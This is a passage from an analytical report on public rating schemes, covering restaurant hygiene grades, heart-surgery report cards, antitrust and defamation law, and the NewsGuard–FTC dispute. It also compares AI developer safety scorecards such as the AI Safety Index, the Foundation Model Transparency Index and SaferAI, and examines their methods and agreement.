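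Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that it would not have. They had planned to use the 20 per cent figure in designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but hospital admissions varied too much for a trial to detect such an effect reliably. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grade cards arrived. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the scheme began.

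Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's test on other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading. There should have been no effect, but they found nearly the same one as in Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie had also assumed that food-related and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and let the two trends differ, the effect disappeared.

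Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but accepted that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. That pattern could arise if the scheme also led restaurants in neighbouring counties to clean up, or if a regional outbreak was ending. Only the outbreak explains why the fall began years before the cards were introduced.

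Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since the 2003 Los Angeles study, and someone cited the study's finding on illness in 61 per cent of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. But without the fall in illness, those findings are no longer evidence that kitchens became cleaner, because the extra 5 per cent in revenue gives restaurants a reason to press inspectors for two more points as well as to clean.

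Ratings in other fields have had mixed effects. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which patients chose better-rated nursing homes only to a "minimal" degree. In another, grades given to schools affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades fluctuated so much by chance.

Public report cards on heart surgery appear to have harmed patients. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues used national Medicare data to compare elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. They found that surgeons and hospitals in the two states had shifted operations towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped to match very ill patients with suitable hospitals, but the researchers concluded that the net result, at least in the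 short run, was higher spending and worse health, especially for the sickest.

The states adjusted their figures for how ill each patient was, but if such an adjustment is slightly too small, surgeons still have a reason to avoid very ill patients. Suppose an average surgeon operates on 80 routine patients with a 1 per cent risk of death and 20 very ill ones with a 10 per cent risk. On average, 2.8 of them will die. If the rater's formula sets the risk for the very ill at only 7 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 2.2, and the surgeon looks 27 per cent worse than average. The same surgeon would look average after turning away all 20 very ill patients.

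Surgeons can see some signs of risk that no database records, so they can choose lower-risk patients in ways the rater can't adjust for. A rater can reduce the damage by also publishing how many high-risk patients each hospital accepts, or by counting what happens to everyone who arrives with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operates.

### Confidential data and antitrust law

Competitors have good reasons to keep some records private. A ferry company's maintenance schedule, for example, shows when each ship will be out of service, which would help a rival plan its fares. But a company can also label an embarrassing record a trade secret, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it really is one.

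Raters often need less confidential information than companies fear. CMS takes staffing hours from nursing homes' payroll records and publishes the hours of care per resident, so competing homes learn nothing about wages. When the score depends on the sensitive details themselves, the rater or an outside auditor can read them in confidence and publish the score with a description of what they checked. Readers then have to trust whoever read the details, as patients in New York had to trust the ratings examiner, but they can still see the method, the weights and the name of the person who signed off the result. A rater should not agree to keep its criteria or weights confidential, because they are its own work and reveal nothing about any company.

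Competition law also limits the information competitors can share. US antitrust law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who exchange detailed figures can use them to keep prices up without signing an agreement. In 1996 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce these laws, said they would not normally challenge health care providers for taking part in surveys of prices or wages that met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, and the figures had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each published statistic, no provider could account for more than a quarter of it, and it had to be impossible to work out what any one of them had reported. Both agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, so providers can no longer rely on it, even if a survey meets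 every condition.

A public scorecard does almost the opposite of what the antitrust guidance advises, because it names each company and should be as current as possible. But the guidance was about prices and wages. Publishing safety results carries little antitrust risk, because knowing a rival's accident rate does not help a company charge more. The danger is that companies might exchange other information while preparing their answers, such as launch dates, output or planned spending. They can avoid this by sending their answers only to the rater.

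Antitrust law can also favour disclosure. Dentists in Indiana agreed not to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's finding that the agreement was illegal, because it withheld information that customers wanted and that dentists might otherwise have competed to provide. Any dentist could still refuse alone. By the same reasoning, a ferry company may decline to answer a rater's questionnaire, but ferry companies risk breaking the law if they all agree to decline.

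### Rules that suit the market leader

McDonnell & Miller and the steel conduit makers used standards committees to keep a rival's product out. A leading company can also gain from a rule that all its competitors can meet, if meeting it costs them more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983.

Suppose a rater gives an A only to ferry companies that pay for a yearly outside audit costing $500,000. The audit costs a company with five million passengers a year 10 cents per passenger, but it costs one with 100,000 passengers $5 each, perhaps more than its profit on a ticket. The large company can publicly support the rule on safety grounds, and may sincerely believe in it. Small companies have the opposite bias and will tend to call any expensive precaution unnecessary.

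Some precautions are worth $5 a passenger, so a rule's cost does not show whether the rule is good. The rater needs evidence that the precaution reduces harm and that nothing cheaper would work as well. The rater can also specify the result instead of the method, for example by requiring a crew to evacuate a full ship within a set time. A small company could then meet the standard with good training, whereas a rule based on the leader's practice might require a training department.

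Companies should be able to comment on draft criteria, because they know where a rule would be impractical, but they should not have the deciding vote. The rater should publish each comment with the company's name. Readers should know when the largest company is the only one asking for a stricter rule, although that doesn't prove the rule is wrong.

### Appeals as a delaying tactic

A company can profit from an appeal that postpones publication even if it is certain to lose the appeal. In Los Angeles, an A for hygiene brought a restaurant about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. At that rate, a restaurant with sales of $1 million a year would take in roughly $5,800 more if it could keep an old A on display for six weeks, the maximum under the British food hygiene deadlines. If the appeal is free, the restaurant loses nothing by trying. Some of the insurers that sued over Medicare ratings had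 hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

The British scheme removes part of this benefit by taking the old rating off the public website during the appeal. Publishing the new rating, marked as disputed, removes more of it. A fee, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would also discourage hopeless appeals, but it would have to be low enough for small companies to afford.

Competitors have a stake in one another's appeals because a correction that moves one company up a ranking moves another down, and the second company may fairly ask why. Another advantage of fixed cut points is that correcting Alder's score does not change Birch's grade.

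A rival can also help to expose undeserved high grades, which ordinary appeals do not correct. Birch knows the business, probably employs people who used to work for Alder, and loses passengers while Alder's grade is too high. Few passengers or journalists would be as good at finding the mistake. But Birch would also gain from a false accusation, and the Hydrolevel affair showed the danger of letting a competitor help to decide the case.

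Letting rivals comment after publication, but not take part in the decision, would keep most of the benefit of involving them. Only the rater and the rated company would see the draft report and the evidence behind it, since a rival that saw them early could learn trade secrets or leak an accusation that later proved false. After publication, the rater would list every correction with the reason for it. Anyone could then challenge any score, high or low, if they supplied evidence and disclosed their interest, and someone with no ties to the industry would decide the challenge.

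### When is a rating a protected opinion?

A company that loses its appeal may sue the rater for defamation. To win under US law, it must prove that the rater made a false statement of fact, and a judgement that nobody could prove true or false doesn't count as one. If the company is a public figure, it must also prove "actual malice", which means that the rater published the statement knowing it was false or having serious doubts about it, whether or not the rater bore the company any ill will.

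The malice defence was decisive in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984). In 1970 Consumer Reports, the magazine of the non-profit Consumers Union, wrote in a review of a Bose loudspeaker that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found the statement false because the sound moved only along the wall between the two speakers. The engineer who wrote it said that this was what he had meant, but the judge did not believe him and concluded that he had known the statement was false.

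The Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union by six votes to three. The engineer had used inaccurate words for a strange effect that was hard to describe, and an honest mistake of that kind was not malice. The Court also told appeal judges to examine the evidence of malice themselves rather than just accept the trial judge's view. The decision gives careful testers a lot of room for error, but it came 14 years after the review.

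*Aviation Charter v. ARG/US* (2005), a case about a safety rating, was decided on the other defence. ARG/US sells ratings of air charter companies. Aviation Charter, which had operated the plane in which Senator Paul Wellstone died in 2002, sued over an unfavourable comparison with other operators. A federal appeals court ruled for ARG/US. It accepted that the comparison drew partly on verifiable data, but held that deciding what those data meant for safety was a matter of judgement, so nobody could prove the conclusion false.

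As with Leapfrog's scores, the opinion defence protects the weights and the final grade better than the underlying figures. A C for safety published without the figures would be much harder to challenge. A publisher could not defend a false figure by calling it an opinion, because the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a speaker cannot escape liability by putting "I think" before a false claim of fact.

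A rater that publishes only a letter grade is safer in court than one that shows its data, which gives raters a reason to withhold data. A rater that shows its data can offset some of the added risk by sending its facts to the company before publication. This will catch many of the errors that could lead to a lawsuit, and the rater's care is evidence against malice. If the rater repeats a figure after receiving proof that it is wrong, the company's case becomes much stronger.

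The opinion defence may also be weaker outside defamation law. The Florida ruling against Leapfrog rested on a consumer protection statute and on what the scores led patients to believe. Federal law also lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising costs it sales. If Alder advertised an A that it had obtained with invented training records, Birch could sue Alder without suing the rater.

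### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

A rated company with allies in government may not need to sue. NewsGuard, a US company founded by two journalists in 2018, rates the reliability of news websites from 0 to 100. It uses nine published criteria and sells the results to advertisers, consumers and AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). News sites compete for advertising, so a low score can cost them money.

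NewsGuard gave a score of 20 to the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump. *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (WTOP News, 2026) reports NewsGuard's claim that Newsmax then repeatedly urged Republican lawmakers and regulators to act against it. A Newsmax spokesman said that one of NewsGuard's founders, Steven Brill, was a Democratic activist who had started NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising.

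In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and later its chairman, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly in breach of antitrust law. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records going back to the company's founding, including its methods, its journalists' materials and the names of everyone it had rated. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before asking the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

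The FTC also restricted NewsGuard's customers. It allowed Omnicom, an advertising group, to buy a large rival on condition that Omnicom would not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly asked it to (FTC, 2025). The FTC reasoned that advertising agencies had coordinated their decisions about which sites to avoid. In its federal court complaint of February 2026, NewsGuard (2026) called the condition a "blacklist" that stopped Omnicom from using its ratings.

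In March, the FTC rejected the request to cancel its demand. In its order, the agency assumed that some of NewsGuard's work was protected speech, but found that the demand would not deter an ordinary person from speaking and was not a response to the ratings. The FTC was ruling on a complaint about its own conduct, the same weakness that English judges found in the Care Quality Commission's accuracy checks.

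In April the FTC withdrew the demand. It told the court that it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing clients' money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", among other things, unless the client explicitly asks. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse, since NewsGuard now risked losing those agencies as customers too. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed.

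In August, the FTC repeated its argument that the dropped probe had not harmed NewsGuard (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The appeals court heard the case on 6 October, and its judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the FTC had caused (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The lawyer told them that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones" (MediaPost, 2026, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*).

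Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside antisemitic posts on X, did better in a similar case. It persuaded a judge that an FTC demand for its records was probably retaliation. The appeals court left the judge's order in place by two votes to one, according to Notice & Comment, a law blog. But the FTC was still pressing that demand, whereas NewsGuard's remaining complaint is mainly about what its customers may buy.

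The FTC's concern about coordination is reasonable, because if the largest agencies agree to avoid every site below a certain score, they can ruin a publisher, which cannot take its business elsewhere. But the settlement also restricts an agency that decides alone to buy a rating and follow it, unless the client asks first, even though that agency has not coordinated with its rivals. NewsGuard can still publish any score it likes, but the settlement makes its scores harder to sell to the agencies whose decisions matter most to news sites.

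Publishing its criteria did not protect NewsGuard. A rater that depends on a few large customers for income is vulnerable to anyone who can pressure them. It would be harder to silence if it gave its grades away and relied on many small grants or fees.

### The four standards under competition

Competition defeats a particular version of each standard, as the last column of the table shows, but none of the four fails altogether.

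| Standard | Verdict | Reason | Version that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate data | Holds if adapted | Companies gain by flattering themselves, so the rater needs audits or records that someone else keeps | Unaudited self-reports, as with nursing home falls |
| Open process | Holds if adapted | The rater can publish its criteria, weights and reasons in full, while an auditor checks trade secrets in confidence | Publishing every record, or letting rivals exchange records directly |
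| Independent criteria | Holds | Competition makes independence more necessary, and companies can still comment on drafts | Criteria that the leading company writes or can outvote others on |
| Correction and appeal | Holds if adapted | Short deadlines and a visible "disputed" notice make delay less profitable, and rivals can help to expose grades that are too high | Appeals that hide a bad grade for as long as they last, or that a competitor helps to decide |

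## How are AI developers' safety practices scored?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems sell similar products to the same customers, so those who rate their safety face the pressures of competition. Four public scorecards have graded these companies. The AI Safety Index covers safety practices broadly, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what companies disclose. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. The fourth, AI Lab Watch, was one person's project and has stopped.

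### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. The newest edition on its website is Summer 2026, published in July. Last winter's edition came out in December, so the next one may come out soon.

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute chose companies mainly by how well their models did on a public leaderboard, but also required at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a survey of the companies, which five answered.

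The staff write a grading sheet that sets out the facts about each company side by side, but they do not score the indicators. On tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, Anthropic's entry records that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed its model Claude Opus 4.7 for help with weapons. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are marked "Not Mentioned".

Seven outside experts in AI and its governance read these sheets and gave each company letter grades by domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. Reviewers could decide how much each indicator mattered within its domain, so there is no fixed formula for turning the 37 indicators into grades. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

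The second average gives each of the six domains equal weight, regardless of how many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the ten on information sharing would count for 1.7 per cent of the overall score, and each of the four on governance for 4.2 per cent. Three of the governance indicators are about whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would make up 12.5 per cent of the score. A company's military work, one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, would make up less than 2 per cent.

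### The Summer 2026 results

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use. An A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, and each lower grade is worth 0.3 or 0.4 less, down to 0.7 for a D-. An F is 0. The last column below gives the average of each company's six published domain grades, converted to numbers; the institute does not calculate this average itself.

| Company | Overall grade | Published score | Average of the domain letters |
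|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which covers whether they could control systems at least as capable as people. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, and six of the nine got an F. The Future of Life Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. All the companies except Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published a safety framework.

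The order of the top four is unusually solid. Anthropic's letter is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. No choice of domain weights can reverse an order like that, unlike the order of the invented ferry companies. (One exception lies hidden inside the letters. OpenAI leads the risk assessment domain, although it, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+, so a rater who cared about almost nothing else would put it first.)

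Meta's fourth place depends much more on how the domains are weighted. In Current Harms, the only domain about demonstrated outcomes, Meta has a D-, while the two Chinese companies ranked below it, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, have a C-. Based on the letter grades, Alibaba would overtake Meta if that domain counted for more than about 40 per cent of the total instead of 17 per cent. By comparison, Leapfrog bases half of its hospital grade on harm to patients.

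Of the seven companies in both the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions, six improved on the scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025. Google DeepMind went from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32. Only xAI fell, from 1.23 to 0.65. These gains seem to conflict with the 2026 report's conclusion that companies are in several respects moving backward. Both could be true, since a company can drop a pledge while publishing more test results. The reviewers have no fixed weights, so they may also have changed what they looked for.

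### What the letters hide

Every published score is higher than the average of the letter grades because the institute rounds down when it converts domain scores to letters. A domain score of 1.95 becomes a C-, which counts as only 1.7 in the average in the last column. The difference is largest at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

At least one reviewer must have given Mistral a D- or better in a domain where its published grade is an F. Mistral's overall score is 0.33, so its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. Its one D- accounts for between 0.7 and 1.0 of that, so the five Fs must average between 0.20 and 0.26. They would average zero if every reviewer had given Mistral an F in those domains, because a reviewer's F is worth zero.

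Rounding also explains why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud change places in the last column. Their letters match in five domains. In the sixth, governance, Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F:

Z.ai: (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.57

Alibaba Cloud: (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.68

Alibaba's published letter grades are equal to or higher than Z.ai's in every domain, yet it ranks below Z.ai. The published scores can still be correct. Suppose the reviewers' averages for governance were 0.80 for Alibaba and 0.60 for Z.ai, and Z.ai was 0.052 ahead in each of the other five domains, where both companies received the same letters. Z.ai's leads would total 0.26, compared with Alibaba's 0.20, so Z.ai would be 0.01 ahead when averaged across all six domains.

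Only the numerical domain scores could show whether something like this happened. The grade tables in the full report and in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary give letter grades for the domains. The website also shows desktop readers a chart of domain scores, but a printed table of the numbers would let anyone redo the calculation.

A gap of 0.01 is too small to mean anything, so the two companies are fairly described as tied. Suppose five reviewers graded governance and one of them had given Alibaba a D instead of a D-. Its domain score would rise by 0.3/5, or 0.06, and its overall score by 0.06/6, or 0.01, which would close the gap. The reviewers also disagreed, when grading governance, about how to treat a company with almost no public record. Some found little to evaluate at Z.ai, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

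The same rounding determines some of the headlines. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) takes its title from a finding that the institute stressed. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B-, and only Mistral would fail, because the scores of 0.65 and 0.47 are both closer to a D- than to an F. Rounding down is reasonable, and Leapfrog does it too, but a reader who sees three Fs cannot tell that two of them depend on it.

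The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ in winter 2025, with a score of 2.31, and a C in summer 2026, with a score of 2.28. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a fall of 0.03 lowered the grade and produced a downward arrow in the table. However, the institute's chapter on results lists the 2.28 as a C+.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer or other companies can adapt to many uses. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored the developers of these models on their openness. The latest edition on their website dates from December 2025.

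This index leaves far less to judgement than the AI Safety Index does. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, and a company either earns the point or doesn't. Of these, 34 are about what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people use it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they reached the scores:

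1. They wrote a definition for each indicator, with notes on what would earn the point and an example of a good answer.
2. They contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report on all 100 indicators. Seven agreed.
3. They compiled reports themselves on six others that they considered too important to leave out, with the help of an AI agent that searched for documents. The other ten companies went unscored.
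4. Two team members scored every indicator for every company separately, then discussed the cases on which they differed.
5. They sent each company its scores, considered its reply and settled the final result.

The two scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions, which would give a kappa of roughly 0.75, well above chance. They disagreed on the other 138, or about 11 per company, so a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

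IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. Writer had 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Both sell mainly to businesses, as IBM does. Anthropic had 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, shared last place with 14 each.

A high score shows that a company is open, not that it is safe. IBM earned a point for publishing its model's results on seven kinds of harm, including a score of 0.81 out of 1 for not leaking personal information. Under the indicator's definition, it would have earned the same point with worse results. Many of the 100 indicators, such as how much water a company used to train its model, have little to do with the kind of safety the other scorecards measure.

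Five of the scored companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the ranking, and DeepSeek was the only other company in that range. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a very high one. They also considered whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but knew of no evidence that it does.

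Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, whereas two unrelated companies with their totals would match on about 51. Incentives could explain this similarity, but both are also big companies with similar secrets to protect and similar legal departments, so they might score alike without thinking about their rank.

### Did transparency fall by 17 points?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and the paper concludes that transparency has deteriorated. The size of the fall is misleading because the index changed between the two editions.

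About two-thirds of the fall in the average score comes from a change in which companies were scored. The four companies added in 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Five of the 14 companies scored in 2024 dropped out, and the published averages imply that those five had averaged in the low sixties. The nine companies in both editions lost only 5 to 6 points on average.

The researchers also changed most of the 100 indicators. They kept nine, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could easily lose points.

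Even the average for the nine companies doesn't show that some scores rose while others fell. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Mistral's fall may be partly due to a change in who wrote its report, from Mistral itself in 2024 to the researchers in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports can disclose information that outsiders can't find, and in 2025 they scored about twice as high as the others.

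Some of the decline is nevertheless real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped answering questions they answered in 2024. OpenAI no longer named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Companies were also less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before. The evidence supports a modest overall decline, with steep declines at a few companies. Scoring the nine companies on the nine unchanged indicators would measure the trend more fairly, though 81 answers would be a small sample.

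### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates companies only on their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by SaferAI researchers, scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper gives the score, the passage it is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company or an outsider can therefore dispute a single score, which is much harder with a panel's letter grade.

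Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8, with a median of 18. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a report on SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, 0 per cent means a framework does not mention a practice and 100 per cent means the company carries it out in an exemplary way. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores by that standard are unsurprising in a young industry.

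They therefore added a more realistic benchmark, the score a framework would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. That combined framework would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where it would score 75 per cent and the median company scores 20 per cent. Most companies, for instance, score nothing for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic documents a comparable post. A company could improve its score by copying what its rivals already do.

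The ratings measure what companies have written down, which may not match what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they check whether a commitment is present more than how good it is.

The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for the safety frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index from SaferAI and also draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers assign the grades. The institute reports that SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

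### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman (2025) ran AI Lab Watch alone. The site listed actions that a company could take to prevent a catastrophe and gave seven companies a percentage score in each of several categories. The results varied a lot between categories. In July 2025, Anthropic led on sharing information about risks with 35 per cent, while Google DeepMind had 13. Google DeepMind led on planning for dangerous capabilities with 26 per cent, while Anthropic had 14 and OpenAI had 0.

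Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt site in the post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, writing "I don't feel great about the numbers" and describing the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. A commenter asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 per cent was supposed to mean. The question is worth asking of any of these scorecards. Written criteria explain the scores from SaferAI and the Transparency Index, while only the reviewers' judgement explains those from the AI Safety Index.

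Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its percentages describe companies as they were then. The AI Safety Index still uses the site's list of safety research papers, and the Index's staff add newer ones.

### Do the scorecards agree?

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and SaferAI's July 2025 ratings cover five of them. The table ranks only these companies against each other, with their scores in brackets.

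| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.66) | 1 (46) | 1 (35%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.28) | 3 (35) | 2 (33%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.01) | 2 (41) | 4 (20%) |
| Meta | 4 (1.32) | 5 (31) | 3 (22%) |
| Alibaba | 5 (0.87) | 6 (26) | not rated |
| xAI | 6 (0.65) | 8 (14) | 5 (18%) |
| DeepSeek | 7 (0.47) | 4 (32) | not rated |
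| Mistral | 8 (0.33) | 7 (18) | not rated |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences between the first two columns add up to 18, and n is 8, so ρ is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. This is close agreement for two scorecards designed to measure different things, and much closer than the agreement among the American hospital ratings.

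DeepSeek accounts for half of the 18. It is fourth on transparency and seventh on safety, mostly because the two rankings measure different things. DeepSeek lets anyone download its model and has described the hardware that trained it. It earned 44 per cent of the points for computing power, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. The AI Safety Index gives little credit for such things. It grades companies on risk tests, a safety framework and governance, and DeepSeek has an F in all three.

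Counting only the ten Transparency Index indicators on risks and on measures to reduce them gives Anthropic and OpenAI seven points each, Google three, DeepSeek two, Meta and Mistral one each, and Alibaba and xAI none. OpenAI moves ahead of Google, as in the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek remains above Meta, but by only one point, which is well within the scorers' rate of disagreement.

The gap over xAI is harder to explain, because timing cannot be the main reason. The two indexes assessed xAI about a year apart, and it lost ground on safety in between. But the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, published in the same month as the Transparency Index, ranked xAI fourth of eight companies, while the Transparency Index ranked it joint last of 13. One likely cause is that xAI had answered the Future of Life Institute's surveys until 2026 but did not prepare a report for the Transparency Index.

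SaferAI and the AI Safety Index both assess safety frameworks in nearly the same way, so a disagreement there would be more worrying. In July 2025, both rated Anthropic and OpenAI clearly above the other three developers. SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent and the others between 18 and 22 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers for the Index gave the first two a C and the other three a D+. Meta and Google DeepMind were only two percentage points apart in SaferAI's ratings and received the same grade in the Index.

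The two raters disagree far more about how good the frameworks are than about which company is ahead. In the same month, one gave Anthropic's framework a C and the other gave it 35 per cent. A reader would take the first as a mediocre pass and the second as a clear failure. The scales are based on different ideas of what a company should have achieved by now, so more evidence about Anthropic would not resolve the disagreement.

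The scorecards' agreement about the order is also weaker support than it seems, because they are not independent of one another. All of them rely mostly on what companies publish, so a company that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well on every one. The AI Safety Index also borrows from two of the others. Anthropic's first place among these eight companies is therefore good evidence that it documents its precautions more fully than its rivals do, but much weaker evidence that its products are the safest.

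## Do the AI scorecards meet the same standards?

Neither of the two main AI scorecards fully meets the four standards that came out of the dispute over doctors' ratings. The Transparency Index comes closer, partly because its criteria are easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published the size of its training data, but judging whether it is ready for a dangerous model takes evidence that the company may not publish.

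| Standard | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate data | Partly. Outside tests support some grades, but nobody checks most company claims | Mostly, because it scores whether companies publish something, not whether it is true |
| Open process | Partly. The evidence is public, but each reviewer's grades and weights are not | Yes. Anyone can add up the points |
| Independent criteria | Partly. No reviewer lists a job at a rated company, but the rater campaigns on issues it grades | Mostly. One author took a job at Google, and the team disclosed it |
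| Correction and appeal | No formal procedure in the published method | Partly. Companies can contest scores, but the team that gave the scores decides |

### Can the raters check company claims?

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It has no power to inspect companies, so it chose indicators with some public evidence. It does not score spending on the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. A company that protects its weights poorly could therefore still get a good grade, even though anyone who copied them would have the model.

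Some of the evidence is independent of the companies' own claims. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks, standard tests that outside research groups run on the models. Other evidence comes from news reports and lawsuits. The institute treats benchmark results as a minimum. One of its reviewers called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", since harms such as chatbots encouraging suicide are hard to count or compare.

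Some of the companies' survey answers are easier to trust than others. OpenAI reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and that outside testers had finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Both answers are believable because they make OpenAI look worse. Anthropic told the institute that most of the policies in its safety framework were fully in operation, and Meta's entry has the same wording. That may be true, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed it for the Index.

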